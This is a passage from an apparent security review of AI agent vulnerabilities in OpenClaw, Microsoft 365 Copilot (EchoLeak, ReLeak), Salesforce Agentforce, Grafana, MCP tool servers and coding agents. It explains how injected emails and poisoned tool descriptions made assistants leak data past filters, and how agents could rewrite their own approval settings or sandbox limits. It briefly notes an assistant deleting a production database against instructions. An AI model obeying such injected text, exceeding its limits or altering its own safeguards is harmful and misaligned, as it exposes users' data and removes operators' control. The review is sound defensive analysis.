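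This arrangement lets flaws in different parts combine. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three that together let an attacker who could influence the agent's tool calls run any command on the user's computer. Each flaw was of moderate or high severity and relied on an assumption that was reasonable within its own part of the system, but no check covered the whole path from the model's request to the command. CVSS scores rate flaws one at a time, so they did not reflect what the three allowed together.

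The study appears to cite the wrong advisory for one of the flaws in this chain. It lists two advisories for the three flaws, and one seems to be for CVE-2026-25253, which concerns the control page and not the agent's tools. CVE-2026-26322 better fits the tool flaw that the researchers describe. The apparent error doesn't undermine the chain, which the researchers reconstruct from the repaired code.

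Fixing a flaw in one place did not prevent similar flaws elsewhere, as the March reconnection flaw shows. A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, argues that missing authorisation checks recur with every new platform the project connects to. The post counts 433 CVE records in five months.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues at the University at Buffalo (2026) test more carefully whether the later flaws resembled the earlier ones. They studied 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April, wrote new rules for two code scanners, and tried the rules on 217 later advisories. The scanners detected 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws with their standard rules, and 66.8% and 75.1% with the new rules added. The rates with the new rules were close to those on the earlier advisories.

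The result suggests that many later flaws repeated earlier patterns, but the scoring was lenient. A scanner got credit for an alarm anywhere in a file that the maintainers later changed to fix the flaw. When the researchers checked 50 alarms on OpenClaw's current code by hand, only six were genuine, and rules that raise so many false alarms will sometimes flag the right file by chance.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose that each request carry a record of its origin, and that a shared check use this record before the agent acts. OpenClaw already does part of this for messages between agent sessions. These messages looked like the user's own instructions until the maintainers added a label with their true source. OpenClaw shows the label to the model, which may still ignore it. The proposed check would be stronger because ordinary code would decide whether the action could go ahead.

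### A second classification of the same product

ASTELD, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, is a scheme for comparing agent platforms by six design features, from their architecture to where they run. OpenClaw is its detailed case study. The paper separately sorts OpenClaw's vulnerabilities into six categories:

- abuse of authentication and session trust
- bypasses of the approval step
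- command errors specific to one operating system
- prompt injection
- malicious add-ons
- unsafe configuration

The Texas A&M researchers sorted flaws mainly by location, while Li and colleagues sorted them by attack method, effect and cause. The two classifications still agree on several groups. ASTELD's authentication category largely covers the gateway, and the paper attributes these flaws to trust in local connections. In its most severe example, CVE-2026-22172 (severity score 9.9), the gateway accepted a connecting program's own claim to have administrator rights.

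Li and colleagues describe four CVEs in which the command that OpenClaw checked or showed for approval differed from the one it ran. They compare these to an older class of operating-system flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. Suwansathit and colleagues reach much the same diagnosis of the command policy. Both papers also have a group for prompt injection and one for malicious add-ons.

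ASTELD has no clear place for changeable sender names, although chat channels account for a quarter of the 470 advisories. Few of the advisories cover unsafe configuration, because an owner who exposes a gateway to the internet has not created a flaw in OpenClaw's code. Li and colleagues cite reports of about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet in late March.

The two papers also count different things. ASTELD reports 1,184 malicious skills, while the advisories include 28 flaws in how OpenClaw distributes and loads plugins and skills. Many of the malicious skills carried working malware, so the record includes actual attacks as well as flaws that could allow them.

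The papers' agreement is only modest confirmation, since both draw on the same public vulnerability records. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) instead used 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues. They identified 521 instances of weaknesses, of which 35.3% concerned access control, 18.4% exposure of sensitive data and 16.7% injection. They did not confirm that the reported problems were exploitable. Still, the most common label in the Buffalo study was also an access control weakness, authorisation bypass, with 77 of 446 advisories.

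### Scrutiny, triage and severity

All these studies concern one project that grew very quickly under intense scrutiny. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that the project had received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives an estimate of two or three bug reports a week as normal for a popular open-source project. AI tools now write many such reports, and at least one security company, AISLE, advertises itself as the leading source of OpenClaw disclosures. Another agent product may have fewer advisories only because fewer people have examined it.

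OpenClaw's maintainers closed 746 of the 1,309 reports as invalid and published 535. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, a summary of a talk by Steinberger, gives an earlier count of about 469 published advisories out of 1,142 received. The 470 advisories in the study by Suwansathit and colleagues nearly match that count, so they are probably the ones the maintainers accepted, although the paper's term is "filed". The total therefore probably excludes the many worthless reports, but it depends on the maintainers' judgement, and they closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical.

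The accepted advisories also vary widely in severity. Of the 446 that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. Steinberger argues that even high scores can exaggerate the danger. He says one flaw with the maximum score affected only devices with reduced permissions, a setup people hardly use. He also says one warning about remote code execution applied only to people who had ignored the recommended local or private setup. That argument does not apply to CVE-2026-25253, which affected gateways that accepted only local connections.

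Steinberger's broader position is that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its tools. On this view, a second user's ability to make the agent run commands is part of the intended design. The sender identity flaws are vulnerabilities even by that standard, because they let in people the owner had never approved.

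## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an email that made the assistant send out files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, including Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks about a project, Copilot searches the mail, files and chats that the employee is allowed to see, then writes an answer. Outsiders cannot use a company's Copilot, but it also searches the emails they send to employees.

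In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak private material. The victim did not have to click anything, because asking Copilot an ordinary question could trigger the leak. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), and Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 (critical).

The attack worked because Copilot let a stranger's email direct what it did with the company's files, and because the software that displayed Copilot's answer treated everything in it as safe to load.

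### How an answer could carry data out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for material relevant to the user's question and adds it to the model's context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the researchers wrote their email to match questions on many subjects, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it eventually. The email stayed in the mailbox, so the attack did not depend on injected text persisting in an assistant's memory.

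The email told the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into its reply to the user. Copilot could not send mail by itself, so the data had to leave through that reply. A reply can contain an image, which the user's software loads by requesting a web address. If the address includes private data, the request delivers that data to whoever runs the server, and the user sees at most a broken image.

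Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The article compares it to a program with few privileges using a more privileged one to reach protected files, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Ravia argues that a precise name helps defenders, as it did with stack overflows, a kind of memory error for which programmers developed a specific defence. Based on this definition, a filter could look for outside text that refers to data beyond itself, but much legitimate business email also does this, such as when a customer asks for a document.

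### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind. According to Ravia, EchoLeak got past four safeguards:

- **A classifier for injected prompts.** It let the email through because the text read like a request to a human employee.
- **A filter that removes outside links from replies.** It recognised only some of the ways to write a link.
- **A content security policy**, which tells the browser which sites a page may load images from. The policy allowed various Microsoft services, and one of them would fetch material from outside addresses on request.
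- **Copilot's references to its sources.** These could have alerted the user to the outside email, but an instruction in the email was enough to make the model omit it.

The classifier and the source references depended on how a model interprets language, so some failures were to be expected. The link filter and the browser policy were ordinary code and settings, and Microsoft could close the gaps in them.

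This list comes from the company that found the flaw. Microsoft's advisory, as reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the problem in one sentence as "Ai command injection" and names no safeguards. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, gives the same sequence of failures and matches each to standard security controls. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public material and did not reproduce the attack, so their paper is not independent confirmation.

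*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect information from the user's inbox and place it in a link. The victim had to click the link for the data to leave. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later EchoLeak removed the need for a click. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before it.

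### Disclosure and repair

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft privately. Microsoft began fixing it in the spring and finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025. Both companies made the vulnerability public on 11 June.

Because Copilot is a hosted service, the repair reached every customer at once, whereas users of OpenClaw or Claude for Chrome needed a new enough version. But outsiders cannot inspect the repaired code, unlike that of Anthropic's extension, and the advisory does not describe what changed. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also cite reports of new options to stop Copilot from using outside mail in some situations. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the repair.

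Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia reports that the company confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it holds the service's logs, but others cannot verify these claims.

Public records rate and classify the flaw differently. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 7.5 (high), based on the assumption that the damage stays within the flawed component. It also gives Microsoft's label, CWE-74, a general category for injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the narrower CWE-77, command injection, but neither label indicates that the flaw involved a language model.

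### The lethal trifecta

On the day EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Five days later, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) set out what these products had in common. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
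- a way to send data out

Copilot had all three, and taking away any one of them completely would have stopped EchoLeak. The costs would have been very different.

Copilot needed private data to answer questions about the company's work, but its access to that data also gave attackers something to steal. Companies can reduce the size of a leak by giving an assistant access to fewer files. Copilot was already limited to what the individual employee could see, but for many employees that includes a great deal of confidential material.

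Keeping out untrusted content would have meant ignoring mail from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral propose a milder restriction: Copilot answers from internal sources unless the user asks it to include outside ones. This should have stopped the attack Aim demonstrated, where Copilot retrieved the hostile email in response to a question about something else. But an account manager who asked what a customer had agreed to would get an incomplete answer by default, and including outside mail would bring back the risk.

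The case study is inconsistent about how well this would work. According to its text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' email to answer questions about internal projects, but its table of defences marks an internal-only default as failing against leaks that need no click. The table is theoretical. The accompanying text refers to "our tests", but the limitations section states that the researchers ran no experiments.

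The least disruptive fix would have been to stop Copilot's replies from loading outside images or linking to outside sites. The model might still have followed the email's instructions, but the data would have stayed within the company. Users would have lost some links and pictures. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon made a similar change to Amazon Q for Business, which stopped displaying links after researchers found a leak. Willison found that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route through which data can leave.

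Microsoft already had a link filter and a browser policy to prevent replies from reaching unapproved sites, but each had a gap. Even blocking that route completely would not stop an attacker's text from distorting the answer that the user reads.

The other common defence is to detect hostile text. Ravia recommends Aim's own product, guardrails that screen for scope violations while the assistant runs. Willison is sceptical of such products because a filter that catches 95% of attacks still misses some, and an attacker can send more than one email. The trifecta is more useful as a design test, and Meta later based its Agents Rule of Two on a similar division.

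### ReLeak: three more exits from the same product

Aim's research team is now Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. On 3 December 2026, the team published three new ways to make Copilot leak data, again without a click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. In each, a hostile email sat in the inbox until an ordinary request led Copilot to retrieve it.

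AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists a different route for the data in each attack: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft had documented that the sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no attacks on real customers.

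*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks and has an interest in that conclusion, but the findings do support a narrower criticism. Blocking the routes by which data can leave a product takes little effort only if there are few of them, and every feature that lets an assistant save files or run code may add another.

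Microsoft has published other advisories with the same title as EchoLeak's, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers one, which also scored 9.3, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* is another. A shared title is weak evidence of a shared cause, so these vulnerabilities may or may not belong to the same family.

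### The same leak in other vendors' products

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed **ForcedLeak**, a leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. An outsider could put instructions in a public enquiry form, and an agent that later processed the enquiry would send out details of sales leads through an image. Salesforce's browser policy still approved an expired domain, which Willison says the researchers registered to receive the data. The outdated CAPTCHA in ShadowPrompt had likewise stayed trusted after it stopped being useful.

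Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking agents' output to untrusted addresses, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. The fix created work for administrators, who had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes a newer assistant that also restricts outside addresses. It hides links by default, and administrators must approve each outside data source, such as Google Drive, before the connection fully works.

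OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records that Capsule Security found prompt injection flaws in both Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The flaws again involved public forms, through which attackers could extract company data. Both vendors released patches.

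**GrafanaGhost.** Companies use Grafana software to monitor their systems and business data. In April 2026, Noma reported that hidden instructions could make Grafana's AI assistant load an image from an attacker's server and send private data along with the request. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* describes another series of failed safeguards, including a check on image addresses that wrongly classified an outside address as safe. Grafana Labs fixed the image component.

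Noma and Grafana Labs disagree about how serious the flaw was. Noma said an attack needed no action from the user. Joe McManus, the security chief at Grafana Labs, replied in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after it had warned about them. Noma maintains that the attack took fewer than two steps and produced no visible warning, according to a summary on daily.dev. No outside party has confirmed either account, so GrafanaGhost is better evidence that a check on image addresses was missing than that data could leak without the user clicking anything.

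Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across a company's project records and documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an indirect prompt injection that leaks both without the user clicking anything. The organisation's restrictions on web search did not prevent the leak.

### Text from a route the product is meant to read

EchoLeak and ShadowPrompt both let an outsider direct an assistant, but they belong to different families. In ShadowPrompt, Claude for Chrome accepted requests from web pages that should not have been able to send any, and a stricter rule could block those pages. Accepting the EchoLeak email was not a comparable mistake, because Copilot's job includes reading mail from strangers. A list of approved senders would block new customers as well as attackers.

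EchoLeak lacked checks that should have applied once a stranger's email was in Copilot's context. Ordinary code should then have limited what Copilot could do with internal files, or at least where its reply could send data.

Some leaks are harder to classify because they begin with a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how one click could make Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search expose emails, files and login codes. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar flaw in Rovo, which Atlassian has fixed. If an assistant treats text in a link as the user's own request, it makes the same kind of mistake as Claude for Chrome did. Screening incoming mail would not correct that mistake, but properly blocking the routes by which data can leave would stop the leak whether the attack began with an email or a link.

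## Model Context Protocol tools: descriptions that change what an agent does

Copilot retrieved the EchoLeak email while answering a question. Agents also read the descriptions of their tools, and with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), almost anyone can write those descriptions.

An MCP server can run on the user's computer or be accessed over the internet. When an agent's software, known as the client, connects to it, the server supplies a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the fields the model must fill in. The client adds this list to the model's context, next to the lists from every other connected server.

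As in the inbox assistant, the model chooses a tool based on its description, and ordinary software carries out the request. The model doesn't receive the server's code, so it cannot check whether the description is accurate.

Tool descriptions must influence the model to be useful. For example, a note in a messaging tool's description that phone numbers need a country code both explains the tool and instructs the model. An attacker who writes a description can therefore disguise a hostile instruction as another technical requirement. This can cause tool confusion, in which text in a tool's name, description or output leads an agent to call the wrong tool or use the right one incorrectly.

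### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, named hostile descriptions "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April. Six days later, it showed what such descriptions could do in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

The researchers connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to two servers. One was trusted and let the agent read and send WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the researchers and offered a harmless-looking tool that returned a random fact. After the user had approved the fact tool, the server replaced its description with one containing instructions for the model on how to use the WhatsApp tools. The agent then sent the user's message history to a number the researchers had chosen, without needing to call the fact tool.

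WhatsApp's encryption gave no protection, because the messages left through the user's own account. Isolating the researchers' server from the rest of the computer would not have helped either, because the server's code did nothing harmful. Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and only part of the text, so a user could easily have approved it.

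The client did not check that a tool's description was still the one the user had approved. According to Invariant Labs, some clients displayed the description at first but did not notify users when it changed. The client also did not keep the two servers apart, so text from one could control how the agent used the other's tools.

The missing approval check is easy to add. Ordinary code can store the approved description and stop when the server sends a different one. That check would have exposed the switch, though the user would still have had to read the new description and recognise the danger.

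Keeping suppliers apart is harder. A browser enforces its rules between origins in code, but a model reads every tool description in one context, with no comparable boundary. A client could instead limit the agent's actions, for example by asking the user to confirm any recipient they had not named. This would make it harder for a message to reach a stranger, though it would not prevent the confusion.

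In another experiment, Invariant Labs sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, without using a hostile server. The agent leaked the user's contacts, much as Copilot had obeyed a stranger's email. Invariant Labs found this attack somewhat harder to carry out and suggested that a tool's output may influence models less than its description does. That is plausible, but the company reported no success rates for either experiment.

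Another security company, Trail of Bits, soon described a similar danger that was not specific to WhatsApp. Its *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) explains how a hostile tool description could make a model pass the user's conversation to an attacker.

### Four problems with different remedies

The WhatsApp demonstration combined three problems that can also occur separately. Discussions of MCP often add a fourth, the dishonest tool.

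| Problem | What goes wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | A tool's description contains hostile instructions to the model | Reviewing the description before the model reads it |
| Interference between tools | One tool changes how the agent uses another, or gets around another's safeguards | Limits that apply to the final action, whichever tools led to it |
| Change after approval | A tool differs from the version the user or a reviewer approved | Comparing the current version with the approved one |
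| Dishonest tool | The tool's code does harm that its description leaves out | Reviewing the code and restricting where it can send data |

People often use "rug pull" for any change after approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, applies the term to new descriptions, new code and redirected server addresses. These changes need different checks. A client that compares descriptions would have detected the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it would miss a change to the server's code that left the description the same.

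A malicious tool can harm the user even when the agent picks the right tool and passes it the correct arguments, because the harmful behavior is in the tool's code.

### postmark-mcp: a dishonest tool

In September 2025, Koi Security found a tool of this kind in actual use. The package, postmark-mcp, was available on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and let an agent send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, whose publisher had impersonated the company.

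The publisher copied a legitimate project from GitHub and added a single line of code, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. That line sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. Postmark says the publisher built trust over 15 versions before adding the line in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of the malicious package, lists the same version.

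ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the fifteen clean versions that came first represent only about two days of good behaviour. SC Media reports 1,500 downloads a week, but that figure does not measure how many people sent mail through the package.

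Koi Security argues that MCP servers differ from ordinary packages because an assistant uses them repeatedly without checking whether something is wrong. The email tool did appear to the model to work normally, but an ordinary program that sends receipts every night would not detect a hidden copy either. Agents may increase the damage by handling more mail, and more private mail, with less supervision.

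postmark-mcp is therefore better understood as an ordinary supply-chain attack, in which someone harms users through software they install, as the publishers of malicious OpenClaw skills did. The false name misled the people who chose the package, while the agent used it as intended. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) classifies it under CWE-506, embedded malicious code, and lists no CVE number. OWASP's list of AI risks also has a supply-chain category.

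This classification affects the choice of defence. A model trained to resist hostile instructions would still have sent the copies, because no hostile instruction was involved. Someone could have caught the change by reviewing the new version's code or by noticing the extra recipient on outgoing mail. Snyk advised users to stop using the malicious versions. Users could not rely on the publisher for a fix, because the publisher was the attacker.

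### Strands Agents Tools: a consent check that depended on the route

Tools can also interfere with one another even when every supplier is honest. Strands Agents Tools is an open-source package of ready-made agent tools from Amazon. One runs Python code on the agent's host computer, but asks the operator for approval first. Another runs several tools in a single call.

AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), published on 25 August 2026, describes an approval check that could fail when a request for the Python tool came through the tool that runs several others. An attacker whose text reached the model could then run code without the operator's consent. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) reproduces the public record, which gives the flaw a severity score of 9.2 (critical). Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5.

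Four earlier advisories for the same package describe related mistakes:

- **15 July.** AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) concerns a memory tool that let the model choose its connection settings, which could expose a stored credential.
- **31 July.** Operators could restrict a credential to approved websites, but the model controlled a setting that could undermine the restriction, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026).
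- **3 August.** In AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), the model could control whether a tool asked for approval before running a command.
- **6 August.** AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) describes memory tools in which the model could choose the label that kept one customer's data separate from another's.

In these four cases, a tool offered the model a field for a security setting that the operator should have controlled. In the August consent flaw, the model could reach such a setting through another tool. In all five cases, the software should have checked for security settings that came from the model and ignored them. It should also have asked for consent at the point where the code ran, whichever route the request had taken.

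Both tools involved in the consent flaw came from Amazon, so separating tools by supplier would not have prevented it. Testing each tool by itself might have missed it too. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in the code of 10,121 public MCP servers. Their software produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 31% of which involved a combination of tools on one server.

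Most of these reports remain unconfirmed. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of them, from a sample of 100 servers, and succeeded with 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved a combination of tools. In all 19, the tool that finally did the harm could not do it alone under the conditions they tested. Twenty cases are too few to estimate how common such combinations are, but they show why testers need to try tools together.

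### Pinned plugins that could still change

Some coding agents already had a defence against changes after approval. These agents install plugins from online catalogues, and a plugin can contain MCP settings and instructions for the agent. A catalogue can pin a plugin to one version of its code, so users get the version a reviewer examined even if the owner later changes the plugin.

In September 2026, the security company AIR reported that this defence could fail in Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository, including someone who had stolen the owner's account, could make an agent install different code, which then ran with the user's access to files and company systems. The attack required no click from the victim,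 but it worked only if the victim had a plugin whose repository the attacker controlled.

The Cursor client in the WhatsApp demonstration did not require the server to keep the description the user had approved. The coding agents had a record of the approved version but did not compare it with what they installed.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses varied:

- **Anthropic** fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June. The release notes do not mention the fix, according to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).
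- **OpenAI** fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the repair on 12 August.
- **Microsoft** had shipped no fix for GitHub Copilot by 21 September, as Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported.
- **Google** said it would not repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

Digital Matters checked the public record on 27 September and found neither a CVE number nor a relevant entry in Copilot's changelog. Most of the technical account comes from AIR, which sells a vetted plugin marketplace and says its customers were unaffected. OpenAI's public changelog offers some independent support, with an entry about verifying pinned plugins.

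AIR argues that catalogues cannot fully solve the problem because the agent decides which code to install. That seems right, and it means careful reviewers could not protect users whose agents lacked the check. AIR also calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem. The postmark-mcp attack reached users through a software library a year earlier, although it relied on a dishonest publisher rather than a flaw in the client.

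### How common these flaws are among public servers

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the official public registry of MCP servers, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and used a scanner to search it for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's alarms by hand and found that 56% were correct. The share ranged from 17% for command injection to 93% for dependencies without a fixed version.

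The scanner raised a high-severity alarm for 11.1% of the servers. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates the true figure at about 7.6%. Most of these servers had an ordinary problem, such as accepting network connections without authentication. One person did all the hand-checking. Nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses, so the estimate measures only risky code.

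The scanner found no poisoned descriptions, which suggests that obvious ones are rare in the registry. But it recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it searched. It could also miss disguised instructions, and a server can send clients a description that does not appear in its published code.

Changes were much more common. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed while keeping the same identifiers. Most of those had edited summaries in the registry, which are separate from the tool descriptions a model reads, and many of the edits were probably harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping their names. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

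Servers with unannounced changes had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity alarm. Poor maintenance could explain both, so the changes may be a useful warning sign even if they don't cause the alarms. Popularity was a poor guide to safety, since a server's GitHub star count had almost no correlation with its number of alarms.

### What the protocol and its clients have changed

The registry appeared after the WhatsApp demonstration, and its earliest records date from September 2025. It keeps a history of each server's summary, software packages and network addresses, but it does not record tool definitions, so a client cannot use it to check whether a tool's description has changed since the user approved it. In March 2026, *MCP-38* found that clients still did not alert users to such changes.

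MCP's scheme for controlling access to servers is optional and inconsistently adopted, according to Zha and colleagues. The protocol leaves most other safeguards to individual servers, including the boundaries between tools. This does little to stop one server from interfering with another, because a legitimate WhatsApp server cannot control the text that another server puts in the model's context.

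Plugins have brought more central control. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and the maker of Cursor published a shared plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that in November, GitHub gave administrators a setting that restricts Copilot's MCP servers and add-ons to those supplied through plugins. The setting reduces the number of suppliers an employee can connect. Its value also depends on Copilot installing the plugin version the administrator approved.

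Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host. Asking again after every tool change would be much more disruptive. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the original tools in the MCP servers it studied had changed by the latest version, and another 22.1% were obsolete. Kraishan suggests giving clients a list of the differences between versions so that users have less to read. But with changes this frequent, many people would probably approve them without reading the list.

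## Coding agents: output that alters the agent's own limits

A coding agent has to change files and run commands on a developer's computer to write software. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all limit what their agents may do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several coding agents that could alter their own limits or something those limits depended on. GitHub Copilot's plugins could also change after approval.

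### What keeps a coding agent to its task

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, edits a file and runs the test again. Four things normally keep it to that job:

- **A working folder.** The agent may change files in the project's folder but not elsewhere.
- **A sandbox.** The operating system stops commands from reaching other files or the internet, whatever the model requested.
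- **An allowlist.** This names the commands that the agent may run without asking.
- **Settings files.** These record the developer's choices for later sessions.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex, a sandbox that determines what Codex can do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask the user. By default, commands have no network access and can write only in the working folder, so Codex would have to ask before downloading a package to fix a failing test.

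Written instructions are much weaker than permission rules. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file "a preference" and a permission rule "a control". *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, a Help Net Security article on a 2026 OWASP report, describes a 2025 case in which Replit's coding assistant, with no attacker involved, deleted a production database after people had told it to change nothing.

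An allowlist is also weaker than a sandbox. *ParseGap* (2026) found that all eight coding agents it examined pass the text of an approved command to a shell, which leaves room for the kind of mismatch that OpenClaw had. Copilot often runs in Microsoft's VS Code editor, whose manual, in *Manage approvals and permissions*, calls automatic approval of commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". The editor's sandbox still applies when the developer has turned approvals off, but it covers only terminal commands.

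### GitHub Copilot: settings the agent could write

Copilot's agent can edit several files in a row, and the developer then chooses whether to keep or undo the changes. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that Copilot saved the edits before the developer saw that choice. This did little harm with ordinary code, because the developer could undo a bad edit. But VS Code reloaded its settings as soon as a settings file changed, and some settings governed Copilot's approvals.

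Copilot's design assumed that an edit would have no effect until the developer had reviewed it. But changes to settings took effect before review, so an attacker who got text to Copilot, for instance through a public bug report, could run code on the developer's computer. Johann Rehberger, who helped find the flaw, describes a general pattern in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* in which an agent that can write files may also be able to change its own security settings.

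Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 on 12 August 2025. Its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), gives a severity score of 7.8 (high) and also credits Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk. It lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14 as affected and fixed in 17.14.12. It gives no version numbers for VS Code, the separate product that GitHub's and Rehberger's accounts are about. CISA's assessment, in MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), listed no exploitation on the day after publication.

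GitHub describes two fixes in VS Code. The agent can no longer edit files outside the working folder, and the editor asks for confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files, such as settings. Both were necessary because VS Code keeps some settings in the user's profile and others inside the project.

According to VS Code's current security guide, the confirmation step cannot guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and automatic approval modes can bypass it. The repair therefore covers only one way of changing the settings file. Codex protects its settings files more directly. According to OpenAI, the Codex sandbox keeps certain settings folders read-only even though they are inside the writable working folder.

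### Codex CLI: a boundary taken from the model's output

The flaw in Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, let the model's output change where the sandbox allowed writes without changing a settings file. When the model requests a command, it can also propose a folder to run it in. Codex could mistakenly treat that folder as the sandbox's writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the developer had started Codex.

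Codex used the model's choice of folder to set the boundary, which let commands write files anywhere the Codex process had permission. It should have treated that choice as a request and checked it against the boundary. The block on network access still applied, which would have made it harder to send stolen files out directly.

OpenAI's advisory attributes the flaw to a bug in how Codex configured the sandbox and does not mention prompt injection. An attacker could have exploited the bug by influencing the model, but the model could also have widened its sandbox on its own by choosing the wrong folder.

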